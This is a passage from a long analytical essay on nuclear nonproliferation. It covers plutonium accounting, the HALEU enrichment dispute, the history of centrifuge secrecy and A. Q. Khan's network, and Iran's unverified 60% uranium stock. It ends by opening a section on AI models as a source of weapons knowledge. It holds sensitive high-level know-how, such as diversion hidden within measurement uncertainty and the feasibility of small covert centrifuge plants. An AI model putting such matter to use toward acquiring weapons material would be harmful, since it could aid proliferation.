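Civilian stocks are large too. Britain holds 140.9 tonnes of separated plutonium, including 24.1 tonnes that belong to other countries, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). A significant quantity is about 0.006 per cent of that total. The declaration is rounded to the nearest tenth of a tonne, which is twelve significant quantities, although the store's own records are more precise. China last filed a declaration for 2016, when it reported 40.9 kg.

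The measurement errors in a working reprocessing plant can also add up to many kilograms. The plutonium is dissolved in acid and moving through pipes, so operators have to estimate the amount from volumes and samples. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A thief or a government could take a good deal of plutonium within that margin without the accounts revealing it. Operators can reduce the uncertainty by taking stock more often, and inspectors add cameras, seals and their own instruments so that they do not depend on the accounts alone.

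An accident in Britain shows how long operators can take to notice that plutonium is in the wrong place. In April 2005 the operators of the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking, probably for months. Liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, had collected on the floor of a sealed concrete cell, which kept it inside the building.

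### The dispute over fuel just under 20%

Several companies want to build small reactors that run on high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). This fuel is enriched to between 10% and 20%, well above the level used in today's power reactors. Because HALEU is below the legal threshold for HEU, companies can hold large amounts of it without the protection that Category I requires.

The 20% enrichment line dates from 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors. Lawrence Hafstad of the Atomic Energy Commission recommended exporting no uranium enriched above 20%. He regarded uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% as insignificant for weapons only if the amount each country received stayed within a limit, which was lower for higher enrichments. The government later dropped the limit on quantity and kept the percentage. This hardly mattered for research reactors with small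 cores, but a fleet of power reactors would need tonnes of the material.

In June 2024 five scientists, among them the veteran weapon designer Richard Garwin and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in the journal *Science* that enough HALEU could be used in a practical weapon without further enrichment, even at somewhat below 20%. They wanted the weapons laboratories to assess the risk, followed by an independent review, because the Department of Energy was promoting the fuel it would be judging. The American Nuclear Society published a rebuttal that September. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's weapons agency, both sides still recommended that it evaluate the risk.

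On 2 January 2025 the agency's head, Jill Hruby, announced plans to commission one from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The nuclear industry pushed back, Maize reported in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*. Hruby left office that month with the change of administration.

The government went ahead with the fuel programme before the question was answered. Congress had provided $2.7 billion in 2024 to start production. The Department of Energy chose companies to receive HALEU in April and August 2025, then selected the reactor company Radiant and NASA in a third round in 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE picks Radiant, NASA for third cycle to receive HALEU*. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) explains that some of the supply comes from surplus HEU, which the weapons agency's own nonproliferation office dilutes for industry. Diluting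 HEU removes material that everyone agrees is dangerous, but it also gives companies more of the disputed fuel.

American security rules for Category II material, which includes large amounts of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), date from 1979. After 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I and III material. It issued no such orders for Category II, because only research and other non-power reactors held material in that category. The NRC's proposal *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) would close this gap. Companies would have to detect a theft promptly, delay anyone trying to carry off material in bulk, and plan for the weaknesses of each site. Existing licence holders could keep their current arrangements.

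The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls this part a "bright spot" but criticizes the rest of the proposal, objecting that some reactor owners could dismiss their armed guards and rely on the local police. The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, to save between $561 million and about $1 billion over thirty years. The package seems to have still been a proposal in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

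The stronger theft rules are worth having whichever side is right about the weapon. They do not settle whether a very large stock of HALEU should count as Category I, and the quantity limit that Hafstad thought essential has not been restored.

### Why governments kept the designs secret

Governments still keep weapon designs secret, even though a capable thief may already have one. The best reason for doing so is that secrecy slows a thief down, and delay matters more to a thief than to a state. A government with its own enrichment plant can work on the design while the plant runs, and its physicists don't risk arrest. A group that has stolen HEU has to finish before the police find it, and each false start that good drawings would have prevented gives the police more time to search.

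This works only if the owner notices the theft, so secrecy depends on good accounting and alarms. A patient group could also do its design work first and steal afterwards. But it would still have to shape real material without having practised on it, and long preparation gives informers and intelligence services more chances to expose the plot. Bethe's "defense in depth" makes more sense against such a group than against the governments that worried him in 1979.

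Governments also keep details of the protection itself secret, and outsiders cannot work these out from library books. In the United States, the details of how a site would defend its material are "Safeguards Information", which is unclassified but closed to the public. In 2026 the NRC proposed letting companies view it on networked computers instead of only on computers with no network connection.

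Secrecy also has drawbacks, as the HALEU dispute shows. The weapons laboratories are best placed to judge whether the fuel is dangerous, but much of their reasoning would be Restricted Data. The public would then have to rely on a conclusion it could not check, much as Taylor's readers did in 1974, when choosing a fuel for the next generation of reactors.

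## Gas centrifuges, Iraq and Libya: when the know-how for making material spreads

In the cases so far, a bomb design was easier to get than the plutonium or enriched uranium for the bomb. But making either material also takes knowledge, and this is the strongest objection to treating knowledge and material as separate problems. If production methods can leak as weapon designs did, more countries will be able to make the material, and controls on it will work only for a time. The gas centrifuge is the best test of this objection. The United States began trying to keep centrifuge technology secret in 1960, and in 1975 a Pakistani metallurgist left the Netherlands with copied designs.

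### Why centrifuge plants are hard to find

Before centrifuges, most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion. Operators pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each barrier separates very little, so a plant needed hundreds or thousands of large compressors to push the gas through one barrier after another. A centrifuge spins the gas, which presses the heavier molecules towards the wall. It separates far more than a barrier does, so the gas goes through far fewer stages.

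A centrifuge plant uses little power and attracts little attention. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, it needs about as much electricity for its floor area as a food-service business, while a diffusion plant needs about sixty times as much. The building can look like any other factory. Very little gas escapes, and nobody can detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away, so inspectors have to know roughly where to look. Wood, Glaser and Kemp also thought that such a plant would not show up in infrared images. That may be too pessimistic, since Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, writes that heat probably revealed North Korea's secret plant at Kangson.

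An enrichment plant poses a weapons risk even if inspectors visit it. A plant that makes fuel for a single large power reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, and its operators could begin the switch within days.

### Gernot Zippe and the attempt at secrecy

The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because its trial machines kept breaking down. After the war, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on the problem. One of them, Gernot Zippe, helped develop a small, simple, reliable centrifuge. The Soviets released him in 1956 but did not let him take any notes. "I had it in my head," he recalled in Electricity Forum's copy of *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. At a meeting in Amsterdam in 1957, he learned that Western researchers were far behind, and he agreed to rebuild the machine at the University of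 Virginia.

Zippe did this work between 1958 and 1960 under an unclassified contract, and his final report went to readers in several countries. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

American officials grew alarmed before Zippe had finished his work. In February 1960, analysts at Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, concluded that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives their original estimates and their 1964 revisions.

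| Type of country, with examples from 1960 | Years needed (1960 estimate) | Years needed without knowledge of US work (1964) | Years needed with it (1964) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 | 9 | About 7 |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8, with foreign help | Not possible | About 9, with advisers and imported equipment |

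According to the 1964 estimates, secrecy would delay a capable country by two or three years. The figures are rough, as the change from 1960 shows, but officials seldom made even rough estimates of this kind for weapon designs.

The US government could classify its own centrifuge research, but West German and Dutch scientists were working in the open. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, tried to persuade these allies to classify their work too. The West Germans worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, which they had promised not to have. They agreed anyway, on condition that the talks stayed confidential. Somebody then leaked the talks to a trade publication, and in October 1960 the story reached the front pages of The Washington Post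 and The New York Times. The attempt at secrecy drew public attention to the technology's value, as also happened in the *Progressive* case nineteen years later.

By early 1961 the American, British, West German and Dutch governments had an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement" to classify new centrifuge work. Nobody involved expected too much of it. When McCone briefed a congressional committee, its chairman asked how secret the machine could be if the Soviets already had it. McCone admitted that controlling the technology might be "an almost entirely impossible thing" and joked that it might be within reach of a group of Chicago gangsters, but he thought control was "worth trying".

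The best argument for trying came from Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research. He pointed out that the Germans had published much of their theory but had not released the practical know-how. Brazil was an example. It had obtained three German centrifuges in the 1950s, after the occupation authorities in Germany had at first blocked the sale. When a senator asked whether Brazil was really unable to copy the machines it had bought, the commission's director of classification said it could not copy them because they "are not the easiest things in the world to produce".

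Burr also reports that by the end of 1966, about 500 or 600 Americans had clearance for centrifuge secrets, 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and around half a million for nuclear weapons. The centrifuge figure was low partly because the programme was small. Even so, the government cleared far fewer people to know about the cheapest way to make bomb material than about the weapons themselves.

### A. Q. Khan and his suppliers

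Centrifuge know-how leaked through a Dutch subcontractor. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were building centrifuge plants through a consortium called Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner, in May 1972. Laufer (2005) reports in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 he spent 16 days translating documents on the more advanced German centrifuges.

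*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a file in the British national archives, puts much of the blame on Dutch security. Khan's employers misunderstood his clearance and gave him secret papers that it did not cover. They let him take documents home to translate, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. A commission of the three governments was supposed to approve any outsider who worked on the project, but nobody told it about Khan. Officials also vetted people only to protect classified information in general, and did not ask whether an employee's home country might want a bomb.

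Four months after India's 1974 test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Accounts differ on how soon anyone suspected him. The British file records no grounds for suspicion before 1975. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he was hired, and that American officials later twice talked the Dutch out of arresting him so that the monitoring could continue. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975. In December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

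The list of companies may have been worth as much as the blueprints, because Pakistan could not yet make many of the parts. Pakistani buyers ordered 6,200 steel tubes and the electrical equipment that drives the motors, much of it from firms Khan knew. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough HEU for a weapon by the mid-1980s. The United States cut off aid in 1979, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December it needed Pakistan's help and imposed no serious sanctions. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983. An appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never received a proper summons, and prosecutors did not try again, partly because they could not get back any of the documents.

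Khan then began exporting. He ordered about twice as many components as Pakistan needed and sold the surplus along with his older machines. Iran reportedly received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995. In 1990 he apparently offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, but the Iraqis suspected a trap and declined. North Korea and Libya later became customers. When Khan confessed on television in 2004, Pakistan's government maintained that he had acted alone. Laufer somewhat doubts this, since military officers from Khan's laboratory had travelled to North Korea with him.

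### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that a country can build centrifuges without stolen plans or foreign parts, although Khan's career suggests that it needs both. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help or any goods that export controls could stop.

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, drew on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and declassified American and British studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he counted 21 programmes and described interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. Fourteen countries had succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

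The teams that developed centrifuges were small. Australia's began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. At Oak Ridge in the early 1960s, a team of at most 15 people took 15 months to master Zippe's machine and get a group of them working together. Countries that developed a simple centrifuge on their own took two years on average. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014, the plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

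Kemp concludes that governments should put less effort into restricting technology and more into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, chiefly fear of their enemies and the hope of status. Most countries that could make weapons, such as Italy and Sweden, have chosen not to. He would keep controls, which he thinks still hinder countries from building more advanced centrifuges or using other routes to a bomb.

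Kemp's evidence is stronger for building a centrifuge than for building a bomb. The two-year average is the time it took to develop a working centrifuge. A weapons programme then has to make many copies, keep them running together, supply them with uranium gas and turn the product into metal. Pakistan took about a decade after Khan's return to produce enough HEU for its first bomb. Most of the countries on Kemp's list never tried to go that far, so we can't tell from their histories how many would have succeeded. The list also leaves out countries that never started, perhaps in some cases because they doubted they could finish. "Nearly all states" is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for any country with a decent engineering industry.

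Montgomery, a political scientist, argues instead that spreading the designs slowed Khan's customers down, and calls the net effect "a nonproliferation success". Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan stole, and his copies were incomplete and in places wrong. They also lacked the tacit knowledge of the people who had chosen each material and tolerance. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler machine to pursue Khan's. Kemp estimates that it took six years to finish the design, three times the average for countries working alone. Iran and Libya inherited the same complicated machine.

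That is too generous, because Pakistan got its bomb, and North Korea chose a better Pakistani centrifuge, learned to make the parts itself and probably has a larger arsenal as a result. The comparison of six years with two also mixes the effect of Khan's design with that of Pakistan's weaker industry. And if a country would have done better without stolen plans, Kemp is right that keeping plans secret achieves little. Montgomery is more convincing on the narrower point that a government buying centrifuge technology can end up with a machine it does not understand.

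### Iraq and the abandoned American method

Iraq began with a much older technology, electromagnetic separation. A magnet bends a beam of uranium atoms, and the heavier ones take a slightly wider curve, so collectors can catch the two kinds separately. The Manhattan Project used machines of this type, called calutrons, to help make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States abandoned the method in 1947 and declassified it in 1949, according to Green Left's *Does Iraq have the bomb?*. It was slow and needed a lot of labour. In 1961 an Oak Ridge chemist considered whether a country might use it secretly and judged it "not appealing enough to be seriously considered".

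Electromagnetic separation appealed to Iraq because Iraqi factories could make much of the equipment and the main items were not on suppliers' nuclear export lists, as exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* explains. The open scientific literature also described this route to enriched uranium more fully than any other, according to a Los Angeles Times (1991) commentary. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, includes an account from Khidhir Hamza, a defector from the programme. He told ISIS that a colleague got into a library on a student's card and copied about 300 reports on magnets and other equipment. Some of Hamza's later claims about Iraqi weapons proved badly wrong, but this one fits what inspectors found.

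The reports were not enough for Iraq, which ran into severe problems with its separators and sought American information that was still classified. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, written by Davis and Kay after the first inspections, put the cost of the whole nuclear programme from 1981 to 1991 at perhaps $5–10 billion, with about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was still 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The Los Angeles Times piece reported that experts believed Iraq would have held a test before the end of 1991, which looks much too early given the inspectors' findings.

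Iraq also started a centrifuge programme in 1987. It made little progress until several disaffected German engineers helped the Iraqis build a version of an old Urenco design, which they tested just before the Gulf War began in January 1991. So a second country got Urenco's technology through people who had worked with it.

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had visited its declared sites for years, but they missed the secret programme because they checked only those sites. After the war a young electrical engineer defected and told American officials about the calutrons, which US intelligence had not known about, according to *The high-stakes shell game Iraq has played with its clandestine nuclear*. The ceasefire gave inspectors far wider powers than usual. Iraq's first declaration still left out its enrichment plants and its weapon-design site, according to FAS. In June 1991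 Iraqi soldiers kept a team led by David Kay out of a site and fired shots, but the inspectors photographed calutrons in crates. On 7 July Iraq sent the United Nations a letter describing what it still called a "peaceful nuclear programme". The Iraq Inquiry reproduces part of the letter.

The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had succeeded in making a nuclear weapon, according to a summary published by the Acronym Institute. Iraq had money, staff and a large library of reports, but it lacked an enrichment process that worked well on an industrial scale, and the war left it no time to develop one. Export controls deserve some credit for helping to push Iraq towards a clumsier method, though they did not stop it. The declassification of 1949 is harder to defend, because officials had asked whether the method was still useful to the United States, when it only had to be good enough for a country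 that wanted a few bombs and didn't mind the cost.

### What Libya bought

Libya had a much smaller scientific workforce than Iraq and tried to buy a complete programme from Khan. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In 2000 it received two samples of a more advanced model and ordered components for another 10,000, or about a million parts. A Malaysian engineering firm signed a $13 million contract to make some of them, and its representatives later said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Libya obtained nearly two tons of uranium gas in 2001. Around the end of that year it received blueprints for a nuclear weapon, apparently Chinese, with Chinese notes in the margins. Khan reportedly made over $100 million from Libya alone.

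American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and had penetrated his network deeply enough to follow parts from the factory. In October 2003 the authorities stopped a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December. The following March another container of parts arrived on the same ship, and Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, reported it to American intelligence and the IAEA.

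By then Libya had weapon drawings, uranium gas and a large pile of components, but it had produced no weapon and was not close to making the uranium for one. It lacked the engineers to assemble the machines, diagnose failures and make replacements. Khan later complained that his Iranian and Libyan customers "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Khan had reason to play down what he had sold, but Kemp also names Libya as the clearest case of a state held back by its own institutions. Qaddafi's government may not have been fully committed either. Montgomery cites a suggestion that it wanted the programme partly as something to bargain away.

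The weapon drawings were the least useful thing Libya bought, because the country had no bomb material. Inspectors could ship the centrifuges to the United States, but they could not rule out that someone in Khan's network had kept another set of the drawings.

### What replaced secrecy

The objection about know-how is right in the long run. The most valuable secrets in this history, how to build a centrifuge that keeps running and which firms will sell the parts, were about making material. Zippe, then Khan, then the German engineers in Iraq spread these secrets, and no government could take them back. But a country with the know-how still needs a plant, trained staff, a supply of uranium and several years before it has any HEU. Since the 1970s, other governments have developed several ways to use those years.

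Export lists came first, and exporting countries extended them after each failure. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control exports of dual-use goods. After Khan's confession, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control such exports and punish private traffickers. The weakness is enforcement, since Khan's network bought from firms in countries that already had controls. ISIS warned that the lists might not delay a programme for long enough, because the designs were still around even though many of Khan's suppliers were out of business. Export lists also don't affect a country that makes everything at home, as Kemp thinks most could.

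Intelligence agencies can, however, track purchases. Khan's customers all used the same parts, so an order for one of those parts was a warning sign. Knowledge of the machines also later helped those who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges. But orders can mislead. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials cited Iraq's orders for aluminium tubes as evidence that it was building centrifuges again, when the tubes were actually for rockets.

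Inspection changed more slowly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to places it has not declared as nuclear. The protocol is voluntary, and neither Libya nor Iran had one in force while they were buying from Khan. According to ISIS, both countries nearly acquired production-scale enrichment plants before other governments could find out and respond. Even with wider access, inspectors depend on satellite images and tips from defectors and spies, because they cannot search a whole country for a building the size of a cafeteria.

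The remaining option is persuasion. A ban on national enrichment plants would be simpler to enforce, but the NPT permits them for peaceful use, and the usual economic argument against them is weak. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if a country's own enrichment cost three times the market price, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more. A government can plausibly justify that as insurance against losing its fuel supply. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, agrees with Kemp that motives matter most and credits the treaty with shaping them. He counts only nine treaty members suspected of secret nuclear work, most of which gave it up. But he lists North Korea among the countries outside the treaty, which makes the treaty's record look better than it is, because North Korea was a member for years before it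 withdrew in 2003.

Threats and promises probably both helped persuade Libya to give up its programme. Its envoys approached Britain in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. The seizure of the *BBC China* came seven months later, so it did not start the talks, though it may have hurried them. Libya got better relations with the West in return. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported the rebels who overthrew and killed Qaddafi. Kemp warned in 2014 that the American role in the Arab uprisings could lead other governments to reconsider the value of nuclear weapons. A state is less likely to trade away a programme if it expects to be attacked afterwards.

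## Iran since June 2025: enriched uranium that inspectors cannot account for

Libya bought drawings and parts but had few people who could use them. Iran, another of A. Q. Khan's customers, learned to build and then improve centrifuges. By June 2025 it had enough uranium enriched to 60% to make about ten weapons if enriched further. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites, and IAEA inspectors have not seen the uranium since.

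### The strikes and the enrichment plants

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and struck more nuclear facilities. A ceasefire began in April, but fighting resumed in July. By November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was calling the situation "neither war nor peace".

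Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, which no inspector has entered. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report from November 2026, in which the agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. It may be an empty hall, but Iran's uranium is already so highly enriched that even a small working plant would matter.

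### 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size, form or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. Dividing that by 25 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for HEU, gives 10.6. The significant quantity is a planning figure. The actual number of bombs would depend on the design and on how much uranium Iran lost in processing, though news reports usually give it as "nine or ten".

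Iran has already done nearly all the work of enriching this uranium to weapons grade. Going from natural uranium to 90% means removing about 992 of every 1,000 atoms, and the centrifuges have already removed about 988. Measured in separative work, with ordinary assumptions about waste, about 97% of the work is done. Bombing the big plants therefore did much more to stop Iran from making new material than to stop it from enriching its existing stock to weapons grade.

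Nobody outside Iran has publicly shown where all of it is. The IAEA estimated that about 200 kg lay in the tunnels at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites a higher estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), that 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 kg at Fordo, with the rest at Natanz. The same article mistakenly gives the IAEA's figure for the whole country, 440 kg, as its figure for Isfahan. The IAEA and ISIS estimates for Isfahan differ by 65 to 87 kg, or about two significant quantities. Most of the uranium is in cylinders roughly the size of scuba tanks, so a crew that could get into the tunnels could take some away without heavy equipment.

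### Continuity of knowledge

After inspectors measure a cylinder of uranium, they can put a numbered seal on it and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact on their next visit and the camera recorded nobody moving the cylinder, they can rely on the old measurement instead of repeating it. The IAEA calls this unbroken record **continuity of knowledge**. Inspectors can maintain it only while they can keep returning to check the seals and cameras.

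The IAEA's knowledge of Iran's nuclear program had gaps before the war. In 2021 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, complained that Iran was not answering requests for access to the agency's monitoring equipment. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, he warned that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge had declined and could decline further. In 2022 Iran removed cameras, including some in workshops that made centrifuge parts, so the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has built since. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, so the uranium figure for June 2025 is precise.

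The gap in the record of the uranium itself began that month. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June 2026 that it had stopped all field checks in February because of the war, and had then resumed them only at the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. The agency normally aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity of HEU within a month, but it has been unable to check on ten significant quantities in Iran for about eighteen months.

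If Iran let inspectors back, they would have to find the cylinders, match them to the old records, weigh them and take samples. If every cylinder turned up with the right contents, most of the doubt about this stock would disappear. In that respect, the job is easier than accounting for plutonium in a working reprocessing plant.

A shortfall would be much harder to resolve. About 42 kg of the 60% uranium, less than a tenth of the stock, contains one significant quantity. If that much were missing, Iran could say the cylinders had burst in the bombing, and inspectors would have to search collapsed tunnels for traces of uranium to test this claim. They would also have to work out what every surviving centrifuge had done since June 2025, largely from Iranian records that they could not check against camera footage.

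The IAEA has formally concluded that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", and four Western governments repeated those words to its board in November, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The agency lacks the evidence to say whether Iran has diverted anything.

### Can force remove know-how?

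The officials and experts in Ynet's August article thought the strikes had slowed Iran's programme significantly without ending it. "The capability is largely still there," said Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, argued that military action alone could not permanently eliminate it. Grossi had already said in June 2025 that nobody could undo the knowledge Iran had.

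Israel also targeted Iran's nuclear expertise by killing more than a dozen nuclear scientists that June. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, argued that losing the whole group at once would set Iran back by years. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over decades. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, expected the blueprints to survive and the next generation of PhD students to work out the rest.

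Two points support Zarka's case. Much of the skill in weapons work is tacit, so killing experienced people does more damage than destroying their files. Israel was also trying to slow the design and construction of an Iranian weapon, which by then would have taken much longer than making the uranium for it. If a dozen people held most of Iran's weapons experience, their deaths could have lengthened that work considerably.

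But outsiders can't tell how much of the experience those people held, or how many colleagues they had trained. Enrichment skill is certainly spread more widely, since Iran has run centrifuge plants for about two decades. Earlier killings did not stop Iran from accumulating enriched uranium. Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past weapons work, was shot dead in November 2020, and Iran began enriching to 60% the following April. This does not prove his death had no effect, because he was a weapons specialist and the decision to enrich further was political.

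So force can probably delay a weapons program, though nobody knows for how long, and the delay only helps if somebody uses it to deal with the uranium. The bombing wrecked the plants that could make more HEU, but it also did serious harm by ending the inspections that had kept track of the HEU Iran already had. Iran shares the blame, since it has kept refusing access, and Grossi has repeatedly found no technical reason why inspectors could not return.

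### Removal, dilution, inspection and seizure

Governments have considered several ways of dealing with the uranium stock, none of which would affect what Iranian engineers know.

Shipping the enriched uranium abroad would set Iran back the furthest. Iran has done this before, sending most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States now wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stock and not resume enrichment, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, is willing to negotiate over the 60% uranium but has ruled out sending it abroad.

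Diluting the uranium inside Iran would meet that condition. Mixing all 440.9 kg with natural uranium to bring it down to 5% would produce about six tonnes of material suitable for reactor fuel. Iran could enrich it again, and about two-thirds of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade would already be done. But Iran would have more than ten times as much work left as it has now, and would need a much larger plant, which is easier to find and bomb. Iran would still have to give inspectors access so they could watch the mixing and confirm that every cylinder had gone in.

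Inspection alone would leave Iran with the uranium but would give other governments warning if Iran moved it. Iran objects that it cannot hold talks on monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran's mission in Vienna has asked for assurances that what it tells inspectors will not help anyone plan an attack. Russia and China agree that full inspections should wait until the attacks and threats end.

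The four Western governments reply that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. They have the better legal argument, since an agreement that a state could suspend whenever it felt threatened would be of little use in the cases that matter most. Iran still has reason to worry, because a verified list of the cylinders' locations would also be a list of targets. The IAEA can keep its reports confidential but cannot promise that nobody will bomb the sites they describe. The agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to get inspectors back, which might start with sites that nobody has much reason to attack.

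The United States has also considered taking the uranium by force. It drew up a plan to send in ground troops, but President Trump stopped it because he feared heavy casualties, Iranian retaliation and damage to the world economy, according to Ynet's *US prepared urgent ground mission to seize Iran’s uranium* (2026). A day later, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) described how Iran had been collapsing tunnels and laying mines at the entrances. This would make it more dangerous to raid the sites and harder to remove the uranium under an agreement, and could help Iran claim that it cannot reach the stock itself. In late July, i24NEWS's *US special forces preparing potential raid to seize Iran’s enriched uranium* (2026) reported new preparations, with Fordo, Isfahan and an underground complex near Natanz as possible targets. Even after a successful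 raid, inspectors might not know whether the soldiers had found all the cylinders.

### When a state refuses access

Safeguards depend on the state letting inspectors in. If it refuses, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, as the board did again with Iran in September 2026. But Russia and China can veto Council action, and in November they issued a joint statement with Iran defending its position. Bernard Baruch tried in 1946 to exempt nuclear violations from the veto but failed, and the system still has no reliable way to make a state comply if a permanent member of the Council supports it.

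Other governments then have to rely on their own intelligence. On 5 December 2026 John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told a defence conference that the United States knows where Iran's enriched uranium is, according to i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026). He called American intelligence on the subject "exquisite". He may be right, at least about Isfahan, where the tunnels are under constant surveillance and anyone digging out cylinders would risk being seen. But he was also defending the president's policy, and the offer of $20 million suggests that his government still lacks some information. American intelligence agencies missed Iraq's calutrons before 1991 and misread its aluminium tubes before 2003. Nobody outside a few governments can check Ratcliffe's claim, and knowing where the cylinders are would not establish how much uranium is still in them.

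Because of the inspections that ended in June 2025, other governments know how much uranium they are looking for and roughly what the containers look like. An agreement could therefore require Iran to present all 440.9 kg or explain any shortfall, but no one could write a similar inventory of what Iran's scientists know.

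## AI systems as a source of weapons knowledge

Weapons programmes have mostly got their expertise from people. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs, Pakistan had A. Q. Khan, and Iraq had a few disaffected German engineers. Governments can vet, watch or arrest such people. They have much less control over a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and work through long technical tasks on its own. One model can advise a great many people at once, and even its developer learns what it can do mainly by testing it.

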